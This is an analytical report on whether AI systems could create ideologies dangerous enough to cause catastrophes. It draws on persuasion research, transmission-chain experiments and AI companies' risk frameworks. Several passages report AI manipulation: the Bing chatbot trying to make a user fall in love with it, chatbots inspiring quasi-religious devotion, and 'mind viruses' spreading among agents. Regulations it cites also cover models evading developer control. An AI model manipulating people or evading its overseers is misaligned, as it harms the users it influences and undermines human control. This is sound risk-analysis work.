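# Can AI systems create ideologies dangerous enough to be catastrophic hazards?

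## The question and the terms it needs

Religions and political ideologies have led large numbers of people to kill, and until recently humans wrote all their texts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write sermons, manifestos and scriptures on request and argue for them in conversation with millions of people at once. Since about 2023, historians, psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether these models could produce a belief system that does catastrophic harm. Most of the evidence comes from older work on how ideas spread and why people join violent movements, and some comes from recent experiments with AI.

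### Harari's warning

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2023) gave the best-known account of the danger in a talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*. Harari argued that AI could threaten civilisation without consciousness or a robot body, because command of language is enough. In his view, gods, money and laws exist only because people tell stories about them, and AI can now write the stories, including "holy scriptures for new cults". His example was QAnon, the American conspiracy movement that formed around anonymous online posts called Q drops, which followers treated as sacred texts. As far as Harari knew, people had written every Q drop and bots had only helped to spread them. He said that religions have always claimed a non-human source for their holy books, and that AI could soon make this claim true.

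Harari then discussed intimacy between people and AI, using the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022 Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and Google fired him. Harari thought the claim was probably false but found it significant that a man would give up a well-paid job for a chatbot, and asked what else AI could induce people to do. Later in the talk, he said that AI doesn't need killer robots because it can "get humans to pull the trigger".

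Harari's remarks about cults and about the trigger come well apart in the talk, and the second concerns language in general. The Jewish Independent's *Yuval Noah Harari warns AI can create religious texts* (2023), like other press reports, combined them and reported that computers might instruct believers to kill. Harari did not explicitly say that an AI scripture would order its readers to kill, but the combined version is a fair account of where the argument leads. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay from the same year, Harari wrote that people may wage whole wars for the sake of an illusion, and feared that AI would trap humanity behind new ones. At Davos in January 2026, The Christian Post reported, Harari asked what governments would do if AIs with legal personhood founded a religion with millions of followers and sent out AI priests and missionaries.

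The argument is only that AI systems could create ideologies dangerous enough to be catastrophic hazards. It rests on two cases, a movement whose texts were written by humans rather than AI and an engineer who lost a job.

### The case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research council CNRS, has made the fullest case on the other side, in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if listening to others had done our ancestors more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening. Since people rely on communication for nearly everything, they must be fairly good at telling useful messages from harmful ones. The most basic check is to compare a message with what one already believes. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, a 2019 paper on the same theory, states that the more a claim clashes with people's existing beliefs, the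 more likely they are to reject it. Good arguments or trust in the speaker can overcome the clash. Mass persuasion usually has little of either, because the message is short and comes from a stranger with something to gain, so audiences tend to accept what they already agreed with.

Mercier argues, according to Harkness's (2020) review, that demagogues have mostly succeeded through repression or by taking up ideas already in circulation, and that their propaganda has worked more as a show of power than as a means of changing minds.

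Mercier also distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. People act on intuitive beliefs without thinking about it, as when they see a desk or hear from a spouse that dinner is at home. Reflective beliefs can be held just as confidently and yet have almost no effect on conduct. Pizzagate is the standard example. During the 2016 American election campaign, websites spread the story that senior politicians, including Hillary Clinton, ran a paedophile ring from the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. Some people sent threats, and one man arrived with a gun, but Harkness notes that most of those who professed the story did no more than leave the restaurant a one-star review. People who really thought that children were captive in the basement would have done much more.

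Doctrine may not be what draws people in. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier said that converts tend to join a religious group because they like its company or its activities, and take on the beliefs afterwards. Mercier also applied the theory to AI and saw little to worry about, because the internet already holds more articles on any topic than anyone will read, and the scarce resource is attention. Hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it costs far more. If AI brings any gain in persuasion, Mercier expects it to come from tailoring arguments to each person, as a brilliant philosopher could with enough time to talk to every reader.

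Mercier admitted to knowing little about language models, and the interview came before most of the large experiments on AI persuasion. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* raises a deeper objection. If people reject what clashes with their views, they are credulous towards what fits them, and a manipulator can exploit that. Someone who wanted to start a murderous movement would only need to find people who already hated or feared the intended target. According to Mercier, Nazi propaganda converted few Germans, but the regime still killed millions. Resistance to persuasion protects people from being talked into new beliefs, but not from neighbours who act on old ones or a state that can compel obedience.

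Another reason for doubt is that dangerous doctrines were plentiful long before computers. Szegőfi's *The Worst Story Ever Told* traces the blood libel, the false story that Jews kill children to use their blood, from its early forms to recent claims that immigrants in Ohio were eating their neighbours' pets. Writing such a story takes no special talent, and people have adapted it to one outside group after another for centuries. If such texts were never scarce, a machine that writes more of them removes no obstacle. Harari would have to reply that AI can write better ones, or that it can do things for a doctrine that a text cannot, such as answer every doubter individually.

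### Memes, ideologies and propaganda

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as an idea, phrase or practice, that people copy from one another. The blood libel and a catchy tune are both memes. Dawkins argued that memes, like genes, become common if they are good at getting copied, whether or not they are true or help the people who carry them. Most memes that spread well are harmless, and a vicious doctrine can fail to spread.

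An *ideology* is a connected set of beliefs about how the world is and should be, which its holders use to decide what to do. The Nazis, for example, combined an old hatred of Jews with claims about race and territory, and derived a programme of conquest and murder from them. Religions are ideologies in this sense, whether or not they are true or dangerous.

*Propaganda* is communication that an organised group sends to a large audience to serve the group's own ends. For example, a government that plans to invade a neighbour may tell its citizens that the neighbour is about to attack. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, a 2025 experiment, found that when such talk led group members to believe they were defending themselves, fewer of them left the effort to others, and harming the other side seemed more permissible.

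Those participants already belonged to the group, so it is important here to distinguish persuasion from mobilisation. *Persuasion* changes what someone believes or prefers. For example, a voter who opposed a new tax hears an argument and now supports it. *Mobilisation* gets people to act, including people who already agree. For example, a supporter of the tax who would have stayed at home gets a reminder and goes to vote. A movement can therefore become more dangerous without gaining converts if more of its existing supporters act.

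### Why 0.9 and 1.1 are so far apart

Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. For a belief, the *reproduction number* is the average number of people each adopter recruits. If ten members of a sect bring in eleven others between them, the number is 1.1.

Suppose a campaign persuades 1,000 people to adopt a new belief and then stops. Each adopter recruits for one round, and their recruits do the same in the next round.

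| Round | New adopters at 0.9 | Total so far at 0.9 | New adopters at 1.1 | Total so far at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 349 | 6,862 | 2,594 | 18,531 |
| 25 | 72 | 9,354 | 10,835 | 109,182 |
| 50 | 5 | 9,954 | 117,391 | 1,281,299 |

Suppose a belief starts with 1,000 followers, and each follower recruits an average of 0.9 others in total. The number of people ever recruited, including the first 1,000, never passes 10,000. If each follower recruits 1.1 others instead, the total passes a million within fifty rounds of recruitment and keeps growing until few people willing to adopt the belief remain. Fifty rounds take about a year if each round lasts a week, and fifty years if each lasts a year. Real beliefs spread less regularly, because recruitment slows once the most receptive people have joined and because some followers leave.

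A small improvement in a message therefore matters much more near the threshold than far below it. If AI made every adopter 20% better at recruiting, a belief's reproduction number would rise from 0.9 to 1.08, and the belief would begin to grow by itself. A belief that started at 0.3 would reach only 0.36 and still die out. AI could also sustain a belief that would otherwise die out. If chatbots converted 1,000 people in every round, a belief with a reproduction number of 0.9 would level off at 10,000 new adopters a round for as long as the chatbots kept converting people at that rate.

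### Three routes

An AI-made belief could begin in quite different ways, and the people or machines behind it would differ too.

A person or group might use AI to design a doctrine. The human supplies the goal, which may be violence from the start, and the AI drafts, revises and argues. This route is the closest to ordinary propaganda, and Mercier's points about attention and supply apply to it most directly.

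A chatbot might also start a belief system without anyone intending it. An essay in The Conversation on AI worship described how chatbots could answer metaphysical questions and users could treat the answers as doctrine. Some chatbots might also produce text that asks for devotion, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did when it tried to convince a user to fall in love with it. Followers might then find a call to violence in the output, or read one into it. The essay predicted that most AI worshippers would be peaceful, as most religious believers are. Accidental belief systems are no longer hypothetical, since the quasi-religious themes known as spiralism arose in long chatbot conversations in 2025. Nobody chooses these doctrines for their capacity to harm, so any one case is less likely to lead to violence, but nobody is limiting the number of cases.

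A belief might instead spread among AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents increasingly exchange messages with one another. Researchers in this area use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that makes an agent that adopts it pass it on to other agents. It could cause harm even if no person believed it, because agents can send money, run code and operate other software. Mercier's argument depends on how humans evolved to judge what they hear, so it is not a reason to worry less about agents.

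### Five links

However it begins, an AI-made belief has to go through five steps before it causes a catastrophe. The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe differs widely between laws and fields of research.

1. Someone or something must compose a belief that spreads, which in practice means one with a reproduction number near or above 1 in some population.
2. The belief must persuade people, or at least win the assent of those already inclined towards it.
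3. Some of those people must act on it, and act violently or destructively, where most would only talk.
4. It must reach enough people, with enough of their attention, for the few who act to become many.
5. Their actions must add up to a catastrophe, which takes large numbers acting together, or a few people with very destructive weapons, or control of a state.

On the agent route, software takes the place of people in the middle three.

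Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If, for illustration, each of the five steps has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all five succeed about 3% of the time. An experiment that proved AI persuasion completely reliable would raise that figure only to about 6%. If one step had a 1% chance, the total would be 1% even if the other four were certain. Pizzagate largely completed the composition and reach steps but led to almost no action.

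Progress on one step can weaken another. Mercier expects any gain in persuasion to come from tailored arguments, but an argument built for one person is hard to pass on to friends whom it does not fit. Much persuasion spreads this way, from the media to one person and then to others, so a chatbot that is very good at convincing individuals might produce converts who cannot persuade anyone else. The danger AI adds also depends on how hard each step was before. If hateful doctrines were always easy to come by, an AI that writes them very well adds little danger, while a modest improvement at whichever step used to stop such movements could add a lot.

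Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small. A chain of steps that succeeds 3% of the time looks safe if someone tries it once, but with fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 80%. Attempts to found a murderous movement are unlikely to be independent, though. If people are hard to move to violence, their reluctance will hinder every attempt.

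## How much harm counts as catastrophic

The minimum death toll in definitions of a catastrophe ranges from about 50 to about 10 million. The choice of threshold matters for AI-made ideologies because one determined believer can kill 50 people, while deliberately killing about 10 million has always taken armies or a state.

### From fifty deaths to ten million

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed the best-known high threshold in their 2008 edited book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They were concerned with risks of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". As a rough guide, a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if some regions escaped it, while one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not. They set no exact cutoff between those figures. The threshold applies whatever the cause, so killings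 by people acting on a doctrine would count in full. The book covers asteroids and pandemics, but also has a chapter on totalitarian government by the economist Bryan Caplan.

California set a far lower threshold in SB 53, its September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, so the number is a political choice rather than a scientific finding.

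A high death toll isn't enough under SB 53. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot convinced a man to shoot sixty people, the case would seem to fit none of these, because the man would be the murderer. But under California criminal law, a person who advises and encourages a murder can be guilty of it, so a model that did the same without oversight might qualify. A court would then have to decide what criminal intent means for a model.

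Two other parts of the law make it a poor fit for ideologies. The law requires a single incident of a certain size, so it would not cover a movement whose members killed a few people at a time in many towns, however high the total. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion would probably apply to a reworked version of an old hatred such as the blood libel. If believers used a model to build a biological weapon, the weapon would bring the case under the law, whatever their beliefs.

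OpenAI's figure lies between the two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't exclude harm done by people an AI has persuaded, but OpenAI excludes most of that harm later, when it decides which capabilities to track.

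The table compares the death tolls of five well-known cases of ideological violence with the three figures.

| Case | Deaths | More than 50 | Thousands | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utøya shooting, Norway, 2011 | 69 | Yes | No | No |
| Jonestown, Guyana, 1978 | More than 900 | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Almost 3,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | About 500,000 to 800,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
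| Taiping Rebellion, China, 1850–1864 | More than 20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Utøya gunman killed more than 50 people on his own, after compiling a manifesto of about 1,500 pages, much of it copied from other people's writing. If 50 deaths count as catastrophic, a belief needs only one follower to cause a catastrophe, and it hardly matters whether the belief spreads.

### Manipulation in company and EU rules

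OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. The first version of its framework had a "Critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 the company dropped the category and introduced five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, it must be measurable, and the harm it threatens must be severe in scale. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021. Once the outcome occurs, its harms must be immediate, or inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

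OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, but didn't say which ones they fail. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company now handles persuasion risks through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

"Net new" would be the hardest criterion for an AI-made ideology to meet, since prophets and propagandists have founded murderous movements without AI. Read literally, the criterion on speed doesn't exclude ideological killing, because it concerns what happens once the outcome has occurred, and the harm of a massacre is immediate and irreversible. A looser reading could count against an AI-made ideology, because movements take time to grow, and their opponents can argue back or arrest the leaders.

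In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and thought the company had only "mundane and reversible" harms in mind. He also reported an evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category. He argued that a model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people of whatever it wanted, including that it was not at that level. This is a good reason to start testing early, but it depends on models coming close to being able to convince almost anyone.

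European rules have since led OpenAI to restore the category in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, uses figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations, election interference or other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The description of manipulation would cover a group that used ChatGPT in a campaign to build a violent movement, but probably not a faith that arose by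 accident in chatbot conversations, because nobody would be running a campaign.

The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a new model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new list of tracked capabilities by early December 2026, so persuasion remains off the existing one.

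Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A Critical Capability Level is the company's term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The latest known wording is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its exchanges with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

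Google's level therefore covers harm done through persuaded people, but with two gaps. Google classes it as misuse, which means someone must be using the model to cause harm, so a faith that arose by accident would again fall outside it. The wording also refers to people who interact with the model, so it's unclear whether it includes anyone they later convert who has never used the model.

Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the level, reasoning that manipulation does its harm slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI also cited society's role in dealing with persuasion, but as a reason to remove persuasion from its framework. Google also tests for the ability to manipulate, and Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that randomly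 assign people to a model that tries to steer them or to a comparison group without AI, then measure changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also write scenarios of how each risk could occur in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

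The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for manipulation. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers, and the underlying concern is damage to democracy and fundamental rights. Harm caused through persuaded people therefore counts even before anyone dies. This makes the Code broader than the other rules, but it does little to distinguish harms of very different severity, such as a rigged election and a genocide.

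### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Doctrines have already contributed to killing on the largest scale, as the researcher David Althaus and co-authors argue in their work on ideological fanaticism. They define fanaticism by three traits. *Dogmatic certainty* is absolute faith in an authority that believers think cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a leader or a party. *Manichean tribalism* is total devotion to one's own side and hatred of an enemy whom believers blame for nearly everything. It is named after an ancient religion that saw the world as a battle between light and darkness. *Unconstrained violence* is a willingness to use any means, usually because believers expect victory to bring a perfect world.

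Althaus and his co-authors think the three traits come in degrees and that the worst danger requires all of them. A Nazi who doubted the doctrine could still change his mind, and hatred without a willingness to use violence leads to little harm. Strong conviction alone isn't enough. Their example is Martin Luther King, who held radical views but stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

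They then looked at intentional mass killing since 1800 and found 116 events with more than 100,000 deaths each, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million, or 68%. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

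The researchers acknowledge that the count depends on several choices. They split the Second World War into three entries, left out accidental famines, and describe some death tolls as very uncertain. The start date also affects the result. The Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800, and profit largely drove both. A list that started earlier would probably give ideology a smaller share.

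Of all these events, the Taiping Rebellion comes closest to a catastrophe that began with a text. Hong Xiuquan, a village teacher who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, read a Protestant missionary tract and concluded from his visions that he was the younger brother of Jesus. He gathered followers in southern China, and in 1853 his army took Nanjing and made it the capital of a rival state for eleven years. But other people read the same tract without starting a rebellion, and the region was already suffering from poverty, banditry and ethnic feuds. The ruling dynasty had also just lost a war against Britain. Both sides fought with great brutality, and hunger and disease caused many of the deaths.

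Critics of Althaus and his co-authors argue that forces of this kind cause most of the harm, and that ideology often merely accompanies them. They point to the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, in which well-armed powers killed enormous numbers of people mainly to gain territory and wealth. On this view, the underlying cause is an imbalance of power, and the remedy is to give potential victims the means to fight back. Germany's resentment after the First World War might have led to another war under a different doctrine, and the Chinese rebels had real grievances. One critic did accept that ideology was to blame for Stalin's Great Purge, which killed hundreds of thousands of people and damaged the Soviet state itself.

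Althaus and his co-authors agree that no single factor explains an atrocity. They list political and economic instability, inequality and the personalities of leaders among the other causes, and claim only that fanaticism was one of the few most important causes in the eight cases. They reply to the point about power that the beliefs of whoever holds it determine what happens. Their example is the United States, which was far stronger than any rival between about 1990 and 2015, when wars between states and mass atrocities were unusually rare.

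Both accounts fit the death tolls, because ideology and power may each have been necessary. Armies and governments did most of the killing in the largest cases, and many of their members were acting on a doctrine. The tolls also can't show whether another doctrine would have led to as much killing. Weimar Germany had many nationalist and antisemitic groups competing for the same supporters, and one of the others might have come to power if the Nazis had failed. Research on propaganda in Nazi Germany and Rwanda tests the effect of messages more directly. The history suggests that followers of an AI-made doctrine, even if there were many of them, would also need a state, an army or an exceptionally destructive weapon to cause 10 million deaths.

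### Most doctrines never kill anyone

Althaus and his co-authors started from the worst atrocities and looked for ideologies behind them. Their findings are little evidence of how dangerous a new ideology is likely to be, just as the fact that every lottery winner bought a ticket is little evidence of what a ticket is worth.

Thousands of religions, sects and political movements have existed since 1800, and very few have killed millions. Nobody has a reliable count of these movements, but suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 gained an organised following and ten of those led to millions of deaths. The chance for any one movement would then be 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 had gained a following, with the same ten causing deaths on that scale, the chance would be 1 in 10,000.

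Doctrines with all three fanatical traits are presumably more likely to cause a catastrophe, but even those usually fall far short of one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected the end of the world, had about 10,000 members in Japan, plenty of money and trained chemists who could make nerve gas. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people.

Counting by years gives a much more alarming figure. Eight of the ten worst atrocities in about 225 years is one every 28 years. Because there are so many doctrines, catastrophes can be fairly frequent even if the average doctrine is very safe. The worst cases cluster in the middle of the nineteenth century and the first two-thirds of the twentieth, and the present rate may well be lower.

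The long history of the blood libel suggests that a shortage of doctrines is not what has limited catastrophes so far. Catastrophes probably depend more on rare opportunities, such as the collapse of a state. If chatbots produced 1,000 new doctrines with organised followings, these would therefore mostly compete with one another, and with old doctrines, for the same few opportunities. Applying the illustrative risk of 1 in 1,000 to each new doctrine gives one extra expected catastrophe, but this probably overstates the danger because it assumes that more doctrines would mean proportionally more catastrophes. More variety could still do harm if it made a more violent doctrine available when an opportunity arose.

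There is also little reason to think that AI-made doctrines would carry the average risk. A doctrine that someone designed for violence would presumably be worse than average, while a faith that began in friendly conversations with a chatbot would probably be milder.

### Deaths that would not have happened without AI

In this report, a *catastrophe* means at least 10 million deaths, the figure from Bostrom and Ćirković. The lower figures are reasonable for regulators, who want to act early, but a lone killer or a small cell can reach them. Only the higher figure would take what Harari feared, a belief system that moves whole societies. *Severe harm* means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, as it does for OpenAI. It needs separate attention because a violent movement is far more likely to kill thousands of people than millions. Neither term includes economic losses, because it would be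 very hard to say how much of a recession or a war's cost was due to a belief.

The size of the harm is only half of the test, because AI must also have made the difference. The *counterfactual effect* is the number of deaths that occur minus the number that would have occurred without generative AI:

deaths caused by AI = deaths with AI − deaths without AI

The comparison is with a world that lacks generative AI but has human preachers, printing presses, social media and every other tool that came before it, much as in OpenAI's "net new" criterion and Google's baseline. Some of the doctrine's followers would have found another cause in that world, so the comparison should not assume that they would have believed nothing.

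Suppose a movement with an AI-written scripture kills 12 million people. If most of its members would otherwise have joined a rival movement that would have killed 11 million, AI is responsible for 1 million deaths. That is severe harm, but it falls short of the threshold. Now suppose that a human-made ideology would have killed 2 million people without AI, but AI helps it recruit and organise until it kills 13 million. AI has added 11 million deaths and passed the threshold, even though it wrote none of the doctrine.

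## What makes a belief spread, and whether AI can search for it

Most new doctrines never gain more than a few followers. To change that, AI would have to produce beliefs that people pass on more readily than the ones humans invent. A model might be good at writing them, or someone might use it to test thousands of versions and keep the best. Psychologists have studied for decades what people pass on and why, and since 2023 researchers have run some of the same experiments on language models.

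### Retelling a story

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the standard experiment, the transmission chain, in 1932. One person reads a short story and writes it down from memory. A second person reads only that version and writes down what they remember, and the chain continues this way, often for just three or four people. The researchers run many chains from the same story. They split the original into small pieces of information, sort the pieces into kinds, and count how many of each kind remain after each retelling. If one kind regularly outlasts another, people have a *transmission bias* in its favour, a tendency to remember, believe or pass on some information more than other information because of its content or source.

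One bias favours news about other people. *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, 2006) tested how well different kinds of information survived as people passed them along a chain. Gossip, defined as information about intense relationships between third parties, reached the end more complete and more accurate than information about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. In a second experiment, information about everyday dealings between people survived just as well as gossip, so a story doesn't need a scandal to have this advantage.

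Retelling also favors bad news. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had 92 chains of four people retell a story that mixed good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and retellers increasingly gave the ambiguous events a bad meaning. In one ambiguous event, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. The blood libel benefits from both biases, since it accuses one group of secretly harming another group's children.

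A third line of research concerns supernatural ideas that are *minimally counterintuitive*, meaning that they break one or two basic expectations about a kind of thing and fit all the others. A ghost walks through walls, for example, but still has wishes and memories like a person. In *Memory and Mystery*, Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006) asked people to memorise lists of two-word phrases, some ordinary, such as "closing door", and others impossible, such as "thirsty door". A week later, people remembered lists with a few impossible phrases better than lists with none or lists made up mostly of them. The researchers also found that the Brothers Grimm's famous folktales were more likely than their forgotten ones to contain just a few impossible things. "Little Red Riding Hood" has two, a talking wolf and the rescue of two people alive from its belly.

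The evidence for this third bias is less consistent. When Bartlett had British students retell a Native American story about a battle with ghosts, the ghosts gradually disappeared from it. Upal (2011), in *Memory, Mystery and Coherence*, tested the claim that two or three counterintuitive ideas make a story most memorable and found a more complicated pattern in which several factors interact.

Remembering a story is also different from believing it. Millions of people can retell "Cinderella" without believing it happened. Online, people can share a story without remembering it. *From Storytelling to Facebook* compared retelling with sharing, using pairs of stories that were identical except for one detail. In one pair, the more disgusting version traced a hospital outbreak to contaminated faeces. In the study, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in chains of three, and another group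 only said whether they would share them. Negative stories did better in both settings, threatening ones did better only in retelling, and disgusting ones had no advantage in either. A doctrine that is easy to remember may therefore gain less from that on social media than it would by word of mouth.

### Who tells it

Stubbersfield (2022) separates biases towards certain content from biases that depend on the speaker or the setting. Prestige bias, the tendency to pay more attention to people whom others respect, is of the second kind. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had speakers with high- and low-prestige regional accents tell a creation story. The accent affected what listeners remembered, but several kinds of content, including social and threatening information, had a larger effect.

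Conformity is a tendency to copy the majority more often than chance would predict. If 80% of a town attends one church, a newcomer who copied a random resident would have an 80% chance of joining it, and a conformist would have a higher chance. Conformity hinders a new doctrine, which starts in the minority, but helps it once believers live mostly among other believers.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people are also more likely to adopt a belief when they see believers act on it. A speaker may gain from convincing others of something he doesn't believe, but listeners can protect themselves by watching what he does. If a stranger says that a wild mushroom is safe and then eats it, he at least believes what he says. Henrich called such acts *credibility-enhancing displays*, meaning acts that show others a belief is sincere because they involve a hardship or risk that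 someone who didn't hold it would avoid. Religious examples include fasting, expensive gifts to a temple and martyrdom. In his mathematical model, a belief and a demanding practice can sustain each other, because believers perform the practice and the people who watch them become convinced enough to perform it too.

Strict rules, such as bans on alcohol or on contact with outsiders, may also help hold a group together by keeping out people who are not committed. This matters in a commune, which fails if too many members leave the shared work to others. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes with more of these rules lasted longer, but secular communes with more of them did not.

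That result may not hold for modern groups. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. Communes with more members, their own land and a longer history were more likely to survive. The study tested religion rather than strict rules, so the two findings don't directly conflict, but the newer one is a reason for caution in crediting a group's survival to its doctrine, since owning land may matter more.

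How a belief spreads also depends on the shape of the social network. A person can catch a cold from one contact, but may join a demanding movement only after several friends have joined. Sociologists call spread that needs reinforcement from several contacts *complex contagion*. Centola (2010) tested it in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* by recruiting more than 1,500 people to an online health community and assigning each of them anonymous "health buddies". In some networks a person's buddies were mostly connected to one another, and in others the connections were random. Participants received a message whenever a buddy joined a health forum.

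The health forum spread faster in the clustered networks than in the random ones and reached more people, about 54% compared with 38%, because people were much more likely to join after hearing from several buddies. A disease would spread faster in the random networks, which have more shortcuts between distant people. Joining a health forum takes little effort and carries little risk. If even that benefits from reinforcement, a belief that could lead someone to lose friends or freedom probably needs more of it. Recruits to violent movements often do come in through people they know, whereas a chatbot, however persuasive, is a single contact.

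### A founder that cannot suffer

A language model can't make sacrifices for a cause, such as fasting, giving away savings or dying. If people come to hold demanding beliefs by watching others make such sacrifices, a doctrine from a model lacks something that has always helped bind believers together. This reason to doubt that AI can create dangerous ideologies will outlast complaints about the quality of AI writing, because better models still won't be able to make sacrifices.

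But human converts can make the sacrifices instead. Most followers of an old religion never saw its founder, but they do see the devotion of their parents and neighbours. QAnon's followers did not know who Q was, and Q gave up nothing in public, but some followers lost friends and family over the movement. Lemoine's dismissal from Google had a similar effect on a small scale, because it made Harari take the episode seriously.

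This explains the second convert and everyone after, but not the first, who has to give something up without having watched anyone else do so. Conversations with chatbots are also usually private, so one user's sacrifice can't help convince another unless they meet or follow each other online. An AI-made doctrine would therefore need a human group early on, and its success would then depend on the group as well as the text. A model could draft strict rules for such a group, but if the secular communes are any guide, the rules would do little to keep it together unless members thought them sacred.

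AI's inability to make sacrifices therefore makes an AI-made doctrine harder to start, but it matters much less once a few dozen people have adopted the doctrine. It doesn't hinder a human prophet who uses AI to write the scripture and makes the sacrifices in person.

### Language models retell stories too

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) used a single model in place of every person in the chain. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments with people and asked it to shorten each one. They then gave each summary back with the same request, for three steps in all, and ran each chain five times.

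ChatGPT's summaries had the same biases as people's retellings. They kept more of the social information than of the other information, by about 32 percentage points, and more of the negative information than of the positive, by about 12 points. The largest gap, about 52 points, was for threats. In a report on a running shoe, for example, a warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles counted as a threat, while a remark that the fabric might smell counted only as negative. The bias towards gender stereotypes was much smaller, at about 6 points.

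People may have these biases because ancestors who ignored threats and gossip did worse. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that a language model learned them from text that people had already written, kept and shared, which therefore reflected human preferences. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes from this that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory probably also operate outside it.

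The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model could invent a contagious story, because ChatGPT only had to shorten stories that people had written. Most of the change also came in the first summary. Researchers later gave models more freedom and ran much longer chains.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran each chain for 50 steps. They told the models to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. They were looking for *attractors*, the points towards which texts drift wherever they start. To find one, they scored each text at the start and end of its chain, for instance on how positive it was, and fitted a straight line:

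final score = a + s × starting score

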